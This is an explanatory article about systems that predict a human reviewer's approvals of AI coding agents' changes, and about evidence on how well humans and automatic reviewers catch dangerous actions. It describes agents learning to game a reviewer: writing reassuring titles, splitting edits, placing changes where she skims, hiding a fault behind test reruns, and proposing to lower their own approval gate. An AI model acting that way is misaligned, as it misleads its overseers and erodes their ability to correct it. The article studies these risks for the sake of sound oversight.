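# How an AI system can learn to predict its human reviewer's approvals, and what review means when the prediction takes over

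## What does it mean for an AI system to model its reviewer?

Many organisations let AI systems propose changes but require a person to approve each change before it takes effect. The AI system is the *proposer*, and the person whose approval is formally required is the *reviewer*. Over months, the reviewer's approvals and rejections form a long record, and anyone who holds it, including the AI system, can use it to predict what the reviewer will approve next. A model that makes this prediction is an *approval proxy*, or "the proxy" for short. At first, the proxy may only spare the reviewer some proposals that have no chance of approval. If its predictions are good, people may let it decide the easy cases and later most cases, until the human is the reviewer mainly in name.

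A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little step-by-step instruction, might maintain its own code and settings, including the tools it calls, the tests that check its work, and the written instructions it starts each task with. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes a month, and one engineer approves or rejects them. If she spent 160 hours a month only on these reviews, she would have just under ten minutes for each change. A spelling correction needs ten seconds, but a change to what the agent can do, or to how much the engineer can later see of what it did, would take days to examine properly. Because the agent is changing itself, a mistake she approves in March can affect the quality of everything it proposes in April.

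### Why the question is practical now

The example only slightly exaggerates how the leading AI laboratories work in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share offering that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

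Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a few months earlier, gave lower figures. Claude's share of merged code (code added to the shared codebase) was more than 80% in May, and daily code per engineer had risen eightfold. Some of the difference in Claude's share may come from how the code was counted. The May figure covered only lines in production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude, and the company's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experiments. Anthropic also concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, but volume still matters for review because useless lines take just as long to read.

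Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change once took four hours to write and one hour to review. If writing time falls to almost nothing, the total falls from five hours to about one, and any further gain has to come from faster review. A laboratory in that position has an obvious reason to look for a substitute for the reviewer.

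Anthropic began to publish how much of its AI research and development is done by AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), though it does none of the work with full autonomy. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before the agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month. If people made a billion such checks in a month at ten seconds each, the work would take more than 17,000 of them full-time.

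OpenAI describes a similar shift. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance was still uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so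 the figures do not isolate a change in the agents' ability.

OpenAI wrote in September that people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. If interventions keep getting rarer, the person's role will shrink towards approving or rejecting the finished work, which is the decision an approval proxy predicts.

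Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic in the autumn and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to AP (2026). Outsiders can only partly check that conclusion, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A doubling of pace is far smaller than a 45-fold rise in code per engineer. The baselines differ, but the amount of material to review has probably grown much faster than the progress it brings.

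### Good, approved, approved on reflection, predicted

The phrase "a change the engineer would approve" can mean several things. One small change from the thousand the agent makes each month is enough to show how they differ.

Some of the agent's tests sometimes fail even when the code is correct, for instance because a network connection was slow. The agent proposes a two-line edit titled "Reduce false alarms in tests". The edit makes the system rerun a failed test up to twice and report a failure only if all three runs fail.

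Whether the change is good depends on its effects. If a test fails by accident in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the edit cuts false alarms to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which is a real benefit. But the edit can also do harm by hiding a real fault. Suppose two of the agent's processes occasionally write to the same file at the same moment, and one test detects this in 30% of runs. After the edit, that test reports the fault in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. The warnings nearly stop, but the fault remains in the code, and some weeks later the agent loses data.

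The engineer's *actual approval* is what she says when asked, with the time and information available. She has a few minutes to review a short edit with a sensible title and passing tests, and she approves it.

Her *considered approval* is what she would say after long, well-informed thought. Given two days, the full logs and a colleague who knows the test system, she would probably notice that a single test accounts for most of the failures, ask why, and reject the edit. Even considered approval can be wrong. If the logs go back only 30 days and the fault did not appear in that period, she could study them indefinitely and still accept a bad change. The idea is also somewhat vague, since two days and two months of thought might lead her to different answers.

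The *prediction* is the proxy's estimate of the chance that she will approve, say 95%. It can be wrong about her. Perhaps a similar retry setting caused an outage last week, and the proxy has learned only from decisions she made before then. She now rejects an edit at a glance, even though the proxy rates it at 95%. Her rejection happens to be right, although she doesn't know about the fault in the file-writing code.

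| | What settles it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change is good | Its effects | Sometimes the engineer, weeks later; sometimes nobody |
| Actual approval | What she says when asked | Everyone, but only for changes she has seen |
| Considered approval | What she would say after long, informed thought | Almost nobody, since she rarely has the time |
| Predicted approval | The proxy's calculation | Anyone who runs the proxy, for any change, in moments |

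Of the four, only the prediction is easy to obtain for all 1,000 changes, which is a reason to use it in place of the others. But a more accurate proxy narrows only the gap between the prediction and actual approval. If 50 of the month's changes are harmful and the engineer, in a hurry, approves 30 of those, a proxy that predicts her decisions without error will approve the same 30.

A disagreement between the proxy and the engineer also doesn't show which of them is closer to her considered view. If the proxy has no data on last week's outage, it may miss a lesson she has just learned from it. But if she rejected a sound change because she was tired, the proxy's prediction, which is based on hundreds of her earlier decisions, may be closer to what she would decide when rested.

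### Classifiers, reward models and reinforcement learning

The simplest approval proxy is a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. A spam filter is another classifier. Its developers start with many thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called its *weights*, until its output matches most of the marks. Given a new email, the filter produces a probability that it is spam, and a cut-off such as 0.9 turns that probability into a decision. For the approval proxy, the categories are approve and reject, and the labels are the engineer's past decisions.

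A *reward model* produces a score instead of a category. Developers train it on human judgements, often records of which of two outputs a person preferred, and then use it to score another model's outputs during that model's training.

Training with such scores is a form of *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that received high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a reward model, from a test that the code passes or fails, or directly from the engineer's approvals.

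How a system uses predictions of its reviewer's approval matters for review. A classifier can sort existing proposals without changing the agent, while reinforcement learning changes the agent and therefore which proposals it will write in future.

### Where the model of the reviewer can sit

**A separate gate.** In the most visible arrangement, the proxy sits between the agent and the codebase. The agent submits a change, and the gate estimates the chance that the engineer would approve it. Changes above a cut-off go straight through, and the rest go to her. Passing a case from the proxy to the human is called *escalation*. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge. That tool looks for bugs and security flaws, so it is an *automatic reviewer*, a model that approves or blocks changes in place of a person, but it isn't necessarily a model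 of any particular person.

A gate has practical advantages for the engineer. It keeps a list of what it passed, so she can check a sample, and she can raise the cut-off or switch the gate off. But in the running example the agent maintains its own settings, so she has to watch whether they include the gate's cut-off. If they do, the agent can propose lowering it, and the gate itself may then decide whether that proposal passes.

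The proposer can also run the proxy itself before submitting a change. The agent drafts five versions of each change, scores them for likely approval, and submits only the one with the highest score. The engineer still decides on 1,000 changes a month, and her formal role is the same, but she never sees 4,000 of the 5,000 drafts the agent wrote.

This can help the reviewer, who no longer has to read four weak drafts to reach a decent one. But her approval rate may climb from, say, 80% to 95%, and she cannot tell from what she sees whether the agent is writing better changes or picking out the ones that look better to her. The discarded drafts could help answer that, if they were kept. Researchers call an agent *approval-directed* if it chooses all its actions by the rating it expects a person to give them.

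**Habits in the proposer's weights.** The hardest case to recognise has no separate proxy. Suppose developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each change the engineer approved and 0 for each one she rejected. Training then strengthens whatever tended to come before an approval. Much of that will be ordinary competence, because correct code gets approved more often than broken code. Some of it may be specific to this engineer. If she tends to reject long edits, the agent may split its work into short ones. If reassuring titles help, the agent will write more of them. If she reads changes to one part of the codebase closely and skims another, more of the agent's edits may end up in the part she skims.

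The agent's behaviour depends on what the engineer tends to accept, although nobody built a model of her. A junior employee learns what a manager will sign in much the same way, without ever writing the rules down. No component produces a probability that the engineer could compare with her own decisions, and there is no cut-off for her to raise. "Model" may be the wrong word for this. The practical consequences are much the same either way, except that developers cannot remove a habit by deleting a file. Somebody has to notice the habit, and then developers have to retrain the agent. A change of reviewer might expose the habit. If a second, equally careful engineer takes over and the approval rate drops sharply, some of what the agent had learned was probably about the first engineer rather than about good code.

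## How does a system learn to predict approvals from past decisions?

A separate gate is the easiest kind of approval proxy to build, because it needs only a record of past decisions and a standard statistical method. Suppose the engineer who reviews the coding agent's 1,000 changes a month wants a gate that approves the easy ones without her. The gate's developers must log her decisions, describe each change in numbers, fit a predictor, choose the cut-offs at which the gate acts without her, and correct the predictor as new decisions come in.

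### From a log to a probability

For each change, the log should record the edit as the engineer saw it, her decision, the date and any reason she gave. A predictor trained on the log will also learn from approvals she gave because she was tired, and it will have no decisions to learn from for changes that never reached her.

The developers then turn each change into *features*, numbers that describe it. Some are yes-or-no facts coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the change touches an API file (one that defines how other programs call the code). Others are counts, such as the number of lines added. All of them have to be available before the engineer decides. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used only such features to predict which *pull requests*, changes submitted to a shared codebase for review, the maintainers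 would merge. The features included the length of the title and description, the lines and files changed, the project's popularity and the hour of submission. They excluded reviewers' comments, test results and later edits. A predictor that relied on reviewers' comments would do very well on old data but wouldn't work at the gate, which has to act before those comments exist.

Title and description length were among the most useful features in that study, ahead of most measures of edit size. They may partly reflect how much care the author took. But a predictor that relies on them has learned something about how changes are presented, and the agent can alter a description without improving the code.

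*Logistic regression* is the simplest common way to fit such a predictor. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability of approval:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The constant b sets the prediction for a change whose features are all zero. If w·x + b is 0, the predicted probability of approval is 0.5. A value of 2 gives 0.88, and a value of −2 gives 0.12.

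Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. The developers can do this for the whole log at once, or they can adjust the weights after each decision:

new w = w + η(y − p)x

In this rule, y is 1 if the engineer approved and 0 if she rejected, and η (eta) sets the step size. The difference y − p is the prediction error, so the weights barely move when p is close to y and move more as the error grows. A feature absent from the change has x = 0, so its weight stays the same.

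Suppose the developers fix b at 2 and η at 0.5, and start the weight for "touches an API file" at 0. The agent proposes a change whose only feature is that it touches an API file, and the predictor gives it an 88% chance of approval. The engineer rejects it and the next two like it.

| Rejections so far | Weight for "touches an API file" | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.44 | 0.83 |
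| 2 | −0.85 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −1.23 | 0.68 |

Each rejection lowers the weight a little less than the one before, because the predictor already gave rejection a higher probability. If the engineer now approved an API change, the weight would rise by only 0.5 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.16, so a single approval would not cancel a single rejection. A larger η would make the predictor adapt faster, but an afternoon of bad-tempered rejections would also change its predictions more.

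The developers still have to decide what the gate does with the probability. They might have it approve changes above 0.95, send changes below 0.10 straight back to the agent, and escalate the rest to the reviewer. The right thresholds depend on how bad a wrong approval is compared with interrupting the reviewer.

### A coding agent that learns when to ask

Classifiers have imitated human overseers before. The Atari Blocker, for example, learned to block a game-playing agent's dangerous moves by training on a person's interventions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software, with a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and denials to learn when it should check in.

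Users have reason to want a system that learns from their past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that they often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model that users can barely inspect. When Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers, 13 named subtle bugs that slip past review as a leading concern, but 11 preferred to be consulted only at key milestones.

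Hedwig uses logistic regression with 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much other code it could affect, how risky that type of change usually is, and whether it touches security-related files. Other features record earlier approvals and denials, past test failures, and the coding model's confidence in its own proposal. The initial weights are based on engineering judgement, and they change after every decision. Hedwig stores separate weights for each *repository* (the code for one project), so a developer can be strict in one project and relaxed in another. The coding model never receives the weights or the scores, which makes it harder for the model to fit its edits to them.

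Hedwig checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to a particular folder, before it considers the score. In the demonstration Shukla and colleagues describe, an action that scores above 0.90 goes through silently and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. Hedwig also lets through actions that score between 0.20 and 0.90, but flags them so the developer can inspect them after the run. It stops and asks only when the score is below 0.20.

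With those cut-offs, the API change from the worked example would still go through after three straight rejections, with a score of 0.68. By the same arithmetic, its score would fall below 0.20 only after 14 rejections in a row. Hedwig would probably need fewer, because it counts earlier denials as a separate feature. But the middle band is very wide, and flagging a change for the developer to read afterwards is a weaker form of review than asking beforehand.

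Shukla and colleagues ran a small test of Hedwig with two invented developers, a cautious one who denies changes to APIs, data models and configuration, and a permissive one who approves nearly everything. They generated 20 decisions for each and ran them through the training three times. Hedwig then carried out two routine programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each developer's preferences and judged that four of the operations called for a check-in with the cautious developer and none with the permissive one. For comparison, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did the same tasks with the preferences written out in an instruction file, and once with no file.

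| System | Simulated developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None required |
| Claude Code with instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Permissive | 0 | None required |
| Claude Code without instructions | None (scored as cautious) | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Hedwig caught two changes to function signatures that Claude Code let through, even though the instruction file told Claude Code to ask about such changes. But Hedwig also asked two unnecessary questions for the cautious developer and four for the permissive one. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative. They ran each condition once, no real developer took part, and another judge might have picked different operations. Hedwig also started with training decisions to draw on, while Claude Code had none.

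It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two developers came from learning. Hedwig has a separate fixed rule that relaxes checks on low-risk plans when the approval rate is 90% or more, and the permissive developer's rate was 95%. That rule could explain part of the gap between six check-ins and four.

Some of the published weights are also puzzling. By the paper's convention, a positive shift pushes the prediction towards approval. Yet the weight on risky types of change moved by +0.24 for the cautious developer, who rejects such changes, and by −0.33 for the permissive one, who accepts nearly all of them. A sign may have been reversed, or correlated features may have absorbed the effect. A developer who inspected these weights to see what Hedwig had learned about her could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

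### How much of a person's history does it take?

The best evidence from real people comes from research on data permissions, where researchers have been predicting individuals' decisions since well before AI agents. These decisions are simpler than those in code review, but the learning problem is much the same.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified the Android phones of 131 people. For about a month, participants occasionally got a prompt to say whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to something sensitive, such as their location. They wanted to block 60% of these requests. A classifier then predicted their answers from the circumstances of the request, including whether the app was visible on the screen, and from their earlier answers in similar situations. The design called for asking the person when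 the classifier's confidence was low.

With no answers from a participant, the classifier predicted their decisions correctly 66.6% of the time. After 12 answers, it reached 96.8%. The phone's usual method, which asks once for each app and type of data and then reuses the answer, was right 84% of the time. Just over half of the participants nearly always allowed or nearly always refused requests, which made them easy to predict. For the others, the classifier without personal history was right only slightly more than half the time.

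An earlier predictor by Liu and colleagues left out cases in which a user first denied a permission and later allowed it. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, such conflicts occur nearly half the time in real use, so removing them makes people look more predictable than they are. The coding agent's developers would also be tempted to leave out conflicting decisions, such as when an engineer rejects an edit on Monday and approves a near copy on Thursday.

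AI agents make the problem harder because they request many more kinds of data, including kinds nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Participants saw data requests, such as one from a tax tool for their social security number, and could choose to always share, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. For the prediction task, the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people.

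Their predictor combines two methods. With *in-context learning*, developers put examples in the text they give a language model, without changing its weights. Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the person's earlier decisions, background details such as age range and education, and their attitudes to AI and privacy. *Collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend products, predicts a person's missing answers from the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. Wu and colleagues added the most confident of these predictions to the language model's examples. Adding all of them made the results worse, and the language model tended to follow the predictions even when they were wrong.

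The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time. When its stated confidence was high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but that covered only 25.9% of requests. A system that acted alone only in those cases would still have to ask about nearly three-quarters of all requests. With no personal history, accuracy fell to 66.9%, below the 69.3% it would have reached by always sharing, since participants granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. With decisions from one to four earlier queries, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

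Wrongly granting a request is harder to correct than wrongly refusing one because, as Wijesekera and colleagues point out, a user can grant a refused request later but cannot take back data that an app already has. Wu and colleagues' predictor wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused, or about 350 decisions, compared with 30.6% when it had no history. Among domains, the rate was highest, at 23.3%, in the social domain, which covered text messages, Instagram and dating. Among individual types of data, it was 28.6% for both employment details and travel history.

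With financial data, the errors were mostly mistaken refusals instead. The predictor refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had been willing to allow. It seems to have been cautious with data that almost everyone considers sensitive, and less reliable when a refusal depends on the person.

The predictor's performance also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. It made no wrongful grants for 37.2% of participants, but it was right only 49% of the time for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, notes that a person may let one app have their location and refuse it to another. A single setting for each type of data could not record that difference.

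Two further studies suggest that general information about people is a poor replacement for their own past decisions. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) used Wu and colleagues' data to predict the choices of people new to the model from background traits alone. The best methods reached an *AUC* of about 0.68. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which actions users want from AI research assistants, a user's own past choices improved predictions far more than everyone's choices pooled. Adding facts about the user, such as their stated intent and expertise, hardly helped. If a second engineer takes over the review, the first engineer's log may therefore be of limited use in predicting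 her decisions.

The permission study also shows that people's decisions can themselves be mistaken. Wu and colleagues deliberately included some data that the task did not require. When participants wrongly believed the task needed this data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on answers like these would learn to approve sharing unnecessary data.

### Predicting what the reviewer would write

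A yes or no leaves out much of what a reviewer contributes. The engineer often explains a rejection, and the agent may ask her open questions, such as which of two designs she prefers. TeaParty, an individual developer's open-source project, has a proxy that tries to answer open questions as well. *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, its design document, describes the proxy as a language-model agent that predicts in words what the human would say. The proxy makes one prediction from its records of earlier exchanges and a second after reading the plan or finished work, and it attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. At 0.8 or above, the predicted text becomes the answer. Below that, the question normally goes to the human, and the system stores both the prediction and the human's answer to learn from the difference.

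Because the agent rates its own confidence, the design includes safeguards that can lower this rating and make the agent ask the human reviewer. One applies when the record for that kind of decision is more than a week old, and another when the agent's earlier predictions for that kind of decision were right less than 85% of the time. The system also lowers the rating in a random 15% of cases so that it keeps collecting human decisions.

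Another safeguard made the proxy escalate decisions to people until it had enough experience. The developer switched it off because it escalated everything on new projects and people responded by rubber-stamping. A project can also set a gate never to ask a person, in which case the proxy's answer stands however low its confidence, and an empty answer counts as "Approved." The document lists measuring the proxy's accuracy on real escalations as work still to do.

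Language models can already imitate individuals fairly well in writing. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies that a judge could not distinguish from a given user's. Human participants then saw a real message beside the model's version and picked the model's as the genuine one 57% of the time for chat messages and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. But they were judging whether the text sounded like the person, and a model that sounds like the engineer can still approve a change she would have turned down.

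### Learning from comparisons

Reward models often learn from people's choices between two outputs instead of from approvals and rejections. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each output a score r and predicts the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic formula again, with the difference between two scores in place of w·x + b. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. In a reward model, a neural network calculates the score from the text. Training raises the score of the output that people chose and lowers the score of the other, and the correction is larger when the network had ranked the two in the wrong order.

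The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction the same. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank five drafts of a change, but no particular score marks the point at which the engineer would approve one, and she might reject all five.

The comparisons also usually come from many people, so the score is closer to a measure of shared taste than of one reviewer's objections. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of shared taste with pairs of answers that human raters scored highly for general quality. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's wishes and the other ignored them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in at most 75.94% of pairs in any subject area. Bradley–Terry models that the researchers trained on this kind of data scored between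 58% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model could probably learn more about someone with a long record than these numbers suggest. In the main test, the standard reward models received no information about the user, and the data included only one question per person. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, since it had written the answers. Even so, a general reward model looks like a weak substitute for the engineer's own log.

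### Why a 97% accurate proxy can be useless

Suppose the engineer decides on all 1,000 changes in a month herself, approving 970 and rejecting 30. A proxy that approves everything agrees with her 97% of the time but catches none of the 30 rejections. A second proxy flags 50 changes, 20 of which she rejected. It makes 40 errors, 30 false alarms and 10 missed rejections, so its accuracy is only 96%, lower than the first proxy's, even though it catches most of the changes she rejected.

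The second proxy could be valuable. If the engineer read only the 50 flagged changes, she could spend more than three hours on each in the time she now spends on all 1,000. But ten changes that she would have rejected would go through every month. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what is in those ten changes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

A model can predict the outcomes of real pull requests accurately and still miss most rejections. Maintainers merged 91.8% of the pull requests that Pansuriya and colleagues studied, so predicting a merge every time would be 91.8% accurate. Their most accurate model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), reached 92.0%, with an AUC of just 0.676. The published rates imply that it caught only about 5% of the rejected pull requests. Their logistic regression was only 77.2% accurate and caught about 38% of the rejected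 pull requests, but it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the merged ones.

The logistic regression did this because the researchers had given the rarer outcome extra weight in training. In the engineer's case, each rejection would count about 32 times as much as an approval, so 30 rejections would matter as much as 970 approvals. As a side effect, the output no longer matches the real chance of approval. A typical change, which she approves 97% of the time, would get a score of around 50%. The developers would have to correct the probabilities or choose new cut-offs, since a gate that required 0.95 would escalate nearly everything.

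A high AUC can also be misleading. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection and reached an AUC of 0.960 with logistic regression. But 26 of the model's 64 features described reviews and discussion, which mostly do not exist when a change arrives. About 76% of the model's explanatory power came from facts about the submitter, above all whether the same account submitted the change and merged or closed it. When the same account did both, the odds of a merge were about 5,400 times as high. This was true of 77.5% of the merged changes, so a proxy trained on these records would mostly learn that submitters accept their own work.

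## How well do people review, and how do the automatic reviewers replacing them compare?

An approval proxy learns from the reviewer's decisions, so its quality depends on how well she reviews. One measure is the *catch rate*, the share of bad changes that a reviewer, human or automatic, rejects. The hurried engineer who approved 30 of the month's 50 harmful changes had a catch rate of 40%. In ordinary work nobody knows how many harmful changes there were, so researchers usually have to plant some.

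Much of the recent evidence concerns *permission prompts*, in which an agent stops to ask whether it may run a command, edit a file or send something over the network. The engineer in the running example reviews finished changes rather than single steps, but she also gets a short request and has little time for it, so the results are probably relevant to her too.

### One dangerous command per session

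Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. In *auto mode*, a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. To compare it with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

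The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 cases did the tester reject one that it allowed. The remaining cells of the comparison follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
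| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed may also have been harder for people to recognise. A human auditor who paid this little attention would miss nearly all of an automatic reviewer's mistakes.

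Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. *Approval fatigue* is the common name for losing attention after many requests. Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' low catch rate, since they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

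The testers had no project of their own at stake, and someone who did might have read more carefully. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The published results also leave out how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

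A reader could also see from the text of the commands that they were dangerous. The edit that reruns failed tests hides a real fault, yet every line of it looks reasonable. We can infer little from the 89% figure about whether a classifier would catch that edit.

### What people approve in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are routine, and if 97% were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so neither approval rate alone shows that people are careless.

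Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts a task. This isn't a catch rate either, since they may only prefer another approach. But it is more revealing, because users of the same product reject far more often when asked about the direction of the work than when asked about one command in the middle of it.

Many users have arranged to be asked for approval less often. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one *allow-rule*, which lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users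 or only of those with rules. The use of allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users set rules that let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". A command that matches such a rule never produces a human decision, so these rules also leave gaps in the record that an approval proxy would learn from.

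Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without auto mode. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

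Users chose their own mode, so this was not an experiment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for most work but goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more opportunities for serious damage, and some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would come from the work rather than from the reviewer. The sample also covers only flagged sessions, so neither number is the rate of harm in normal use.

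### What software developers say about their own approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test whether the result worked, and ship it.

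People don't give every request the same attention. Just over three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People may therefore think more before approving a deletion than before approving a routine command, even though both approvals appear in a log as the same "yes".

All of this is self-reported by volunteers the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Seven in ten respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, although the two groups differ and the testers had less at stake.

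The study advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because fatigue, habit or a deadline can produce them too. This is a problem for the learning methods in the previous section. Hedwig, for example, relaxes its checks on low-risk plans once a developer approves 90% of requests, and the average Claude Code user already approves more than that.

Rejections can be ambiguous too. A developer who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to that one command, or to any approach that needs the password. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with what they had meant. A predictor trained only on the refusals would have to infer how much each one was meant to rule out.

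### Would better prompts or personal rules help?

People sometimes approve a bad request because the approval prompt leaves out information they need to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

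In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing context matters by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of a prompt. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
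| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but with 20 people per version, the estimated effect on unsafe approvals ranges from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The better prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

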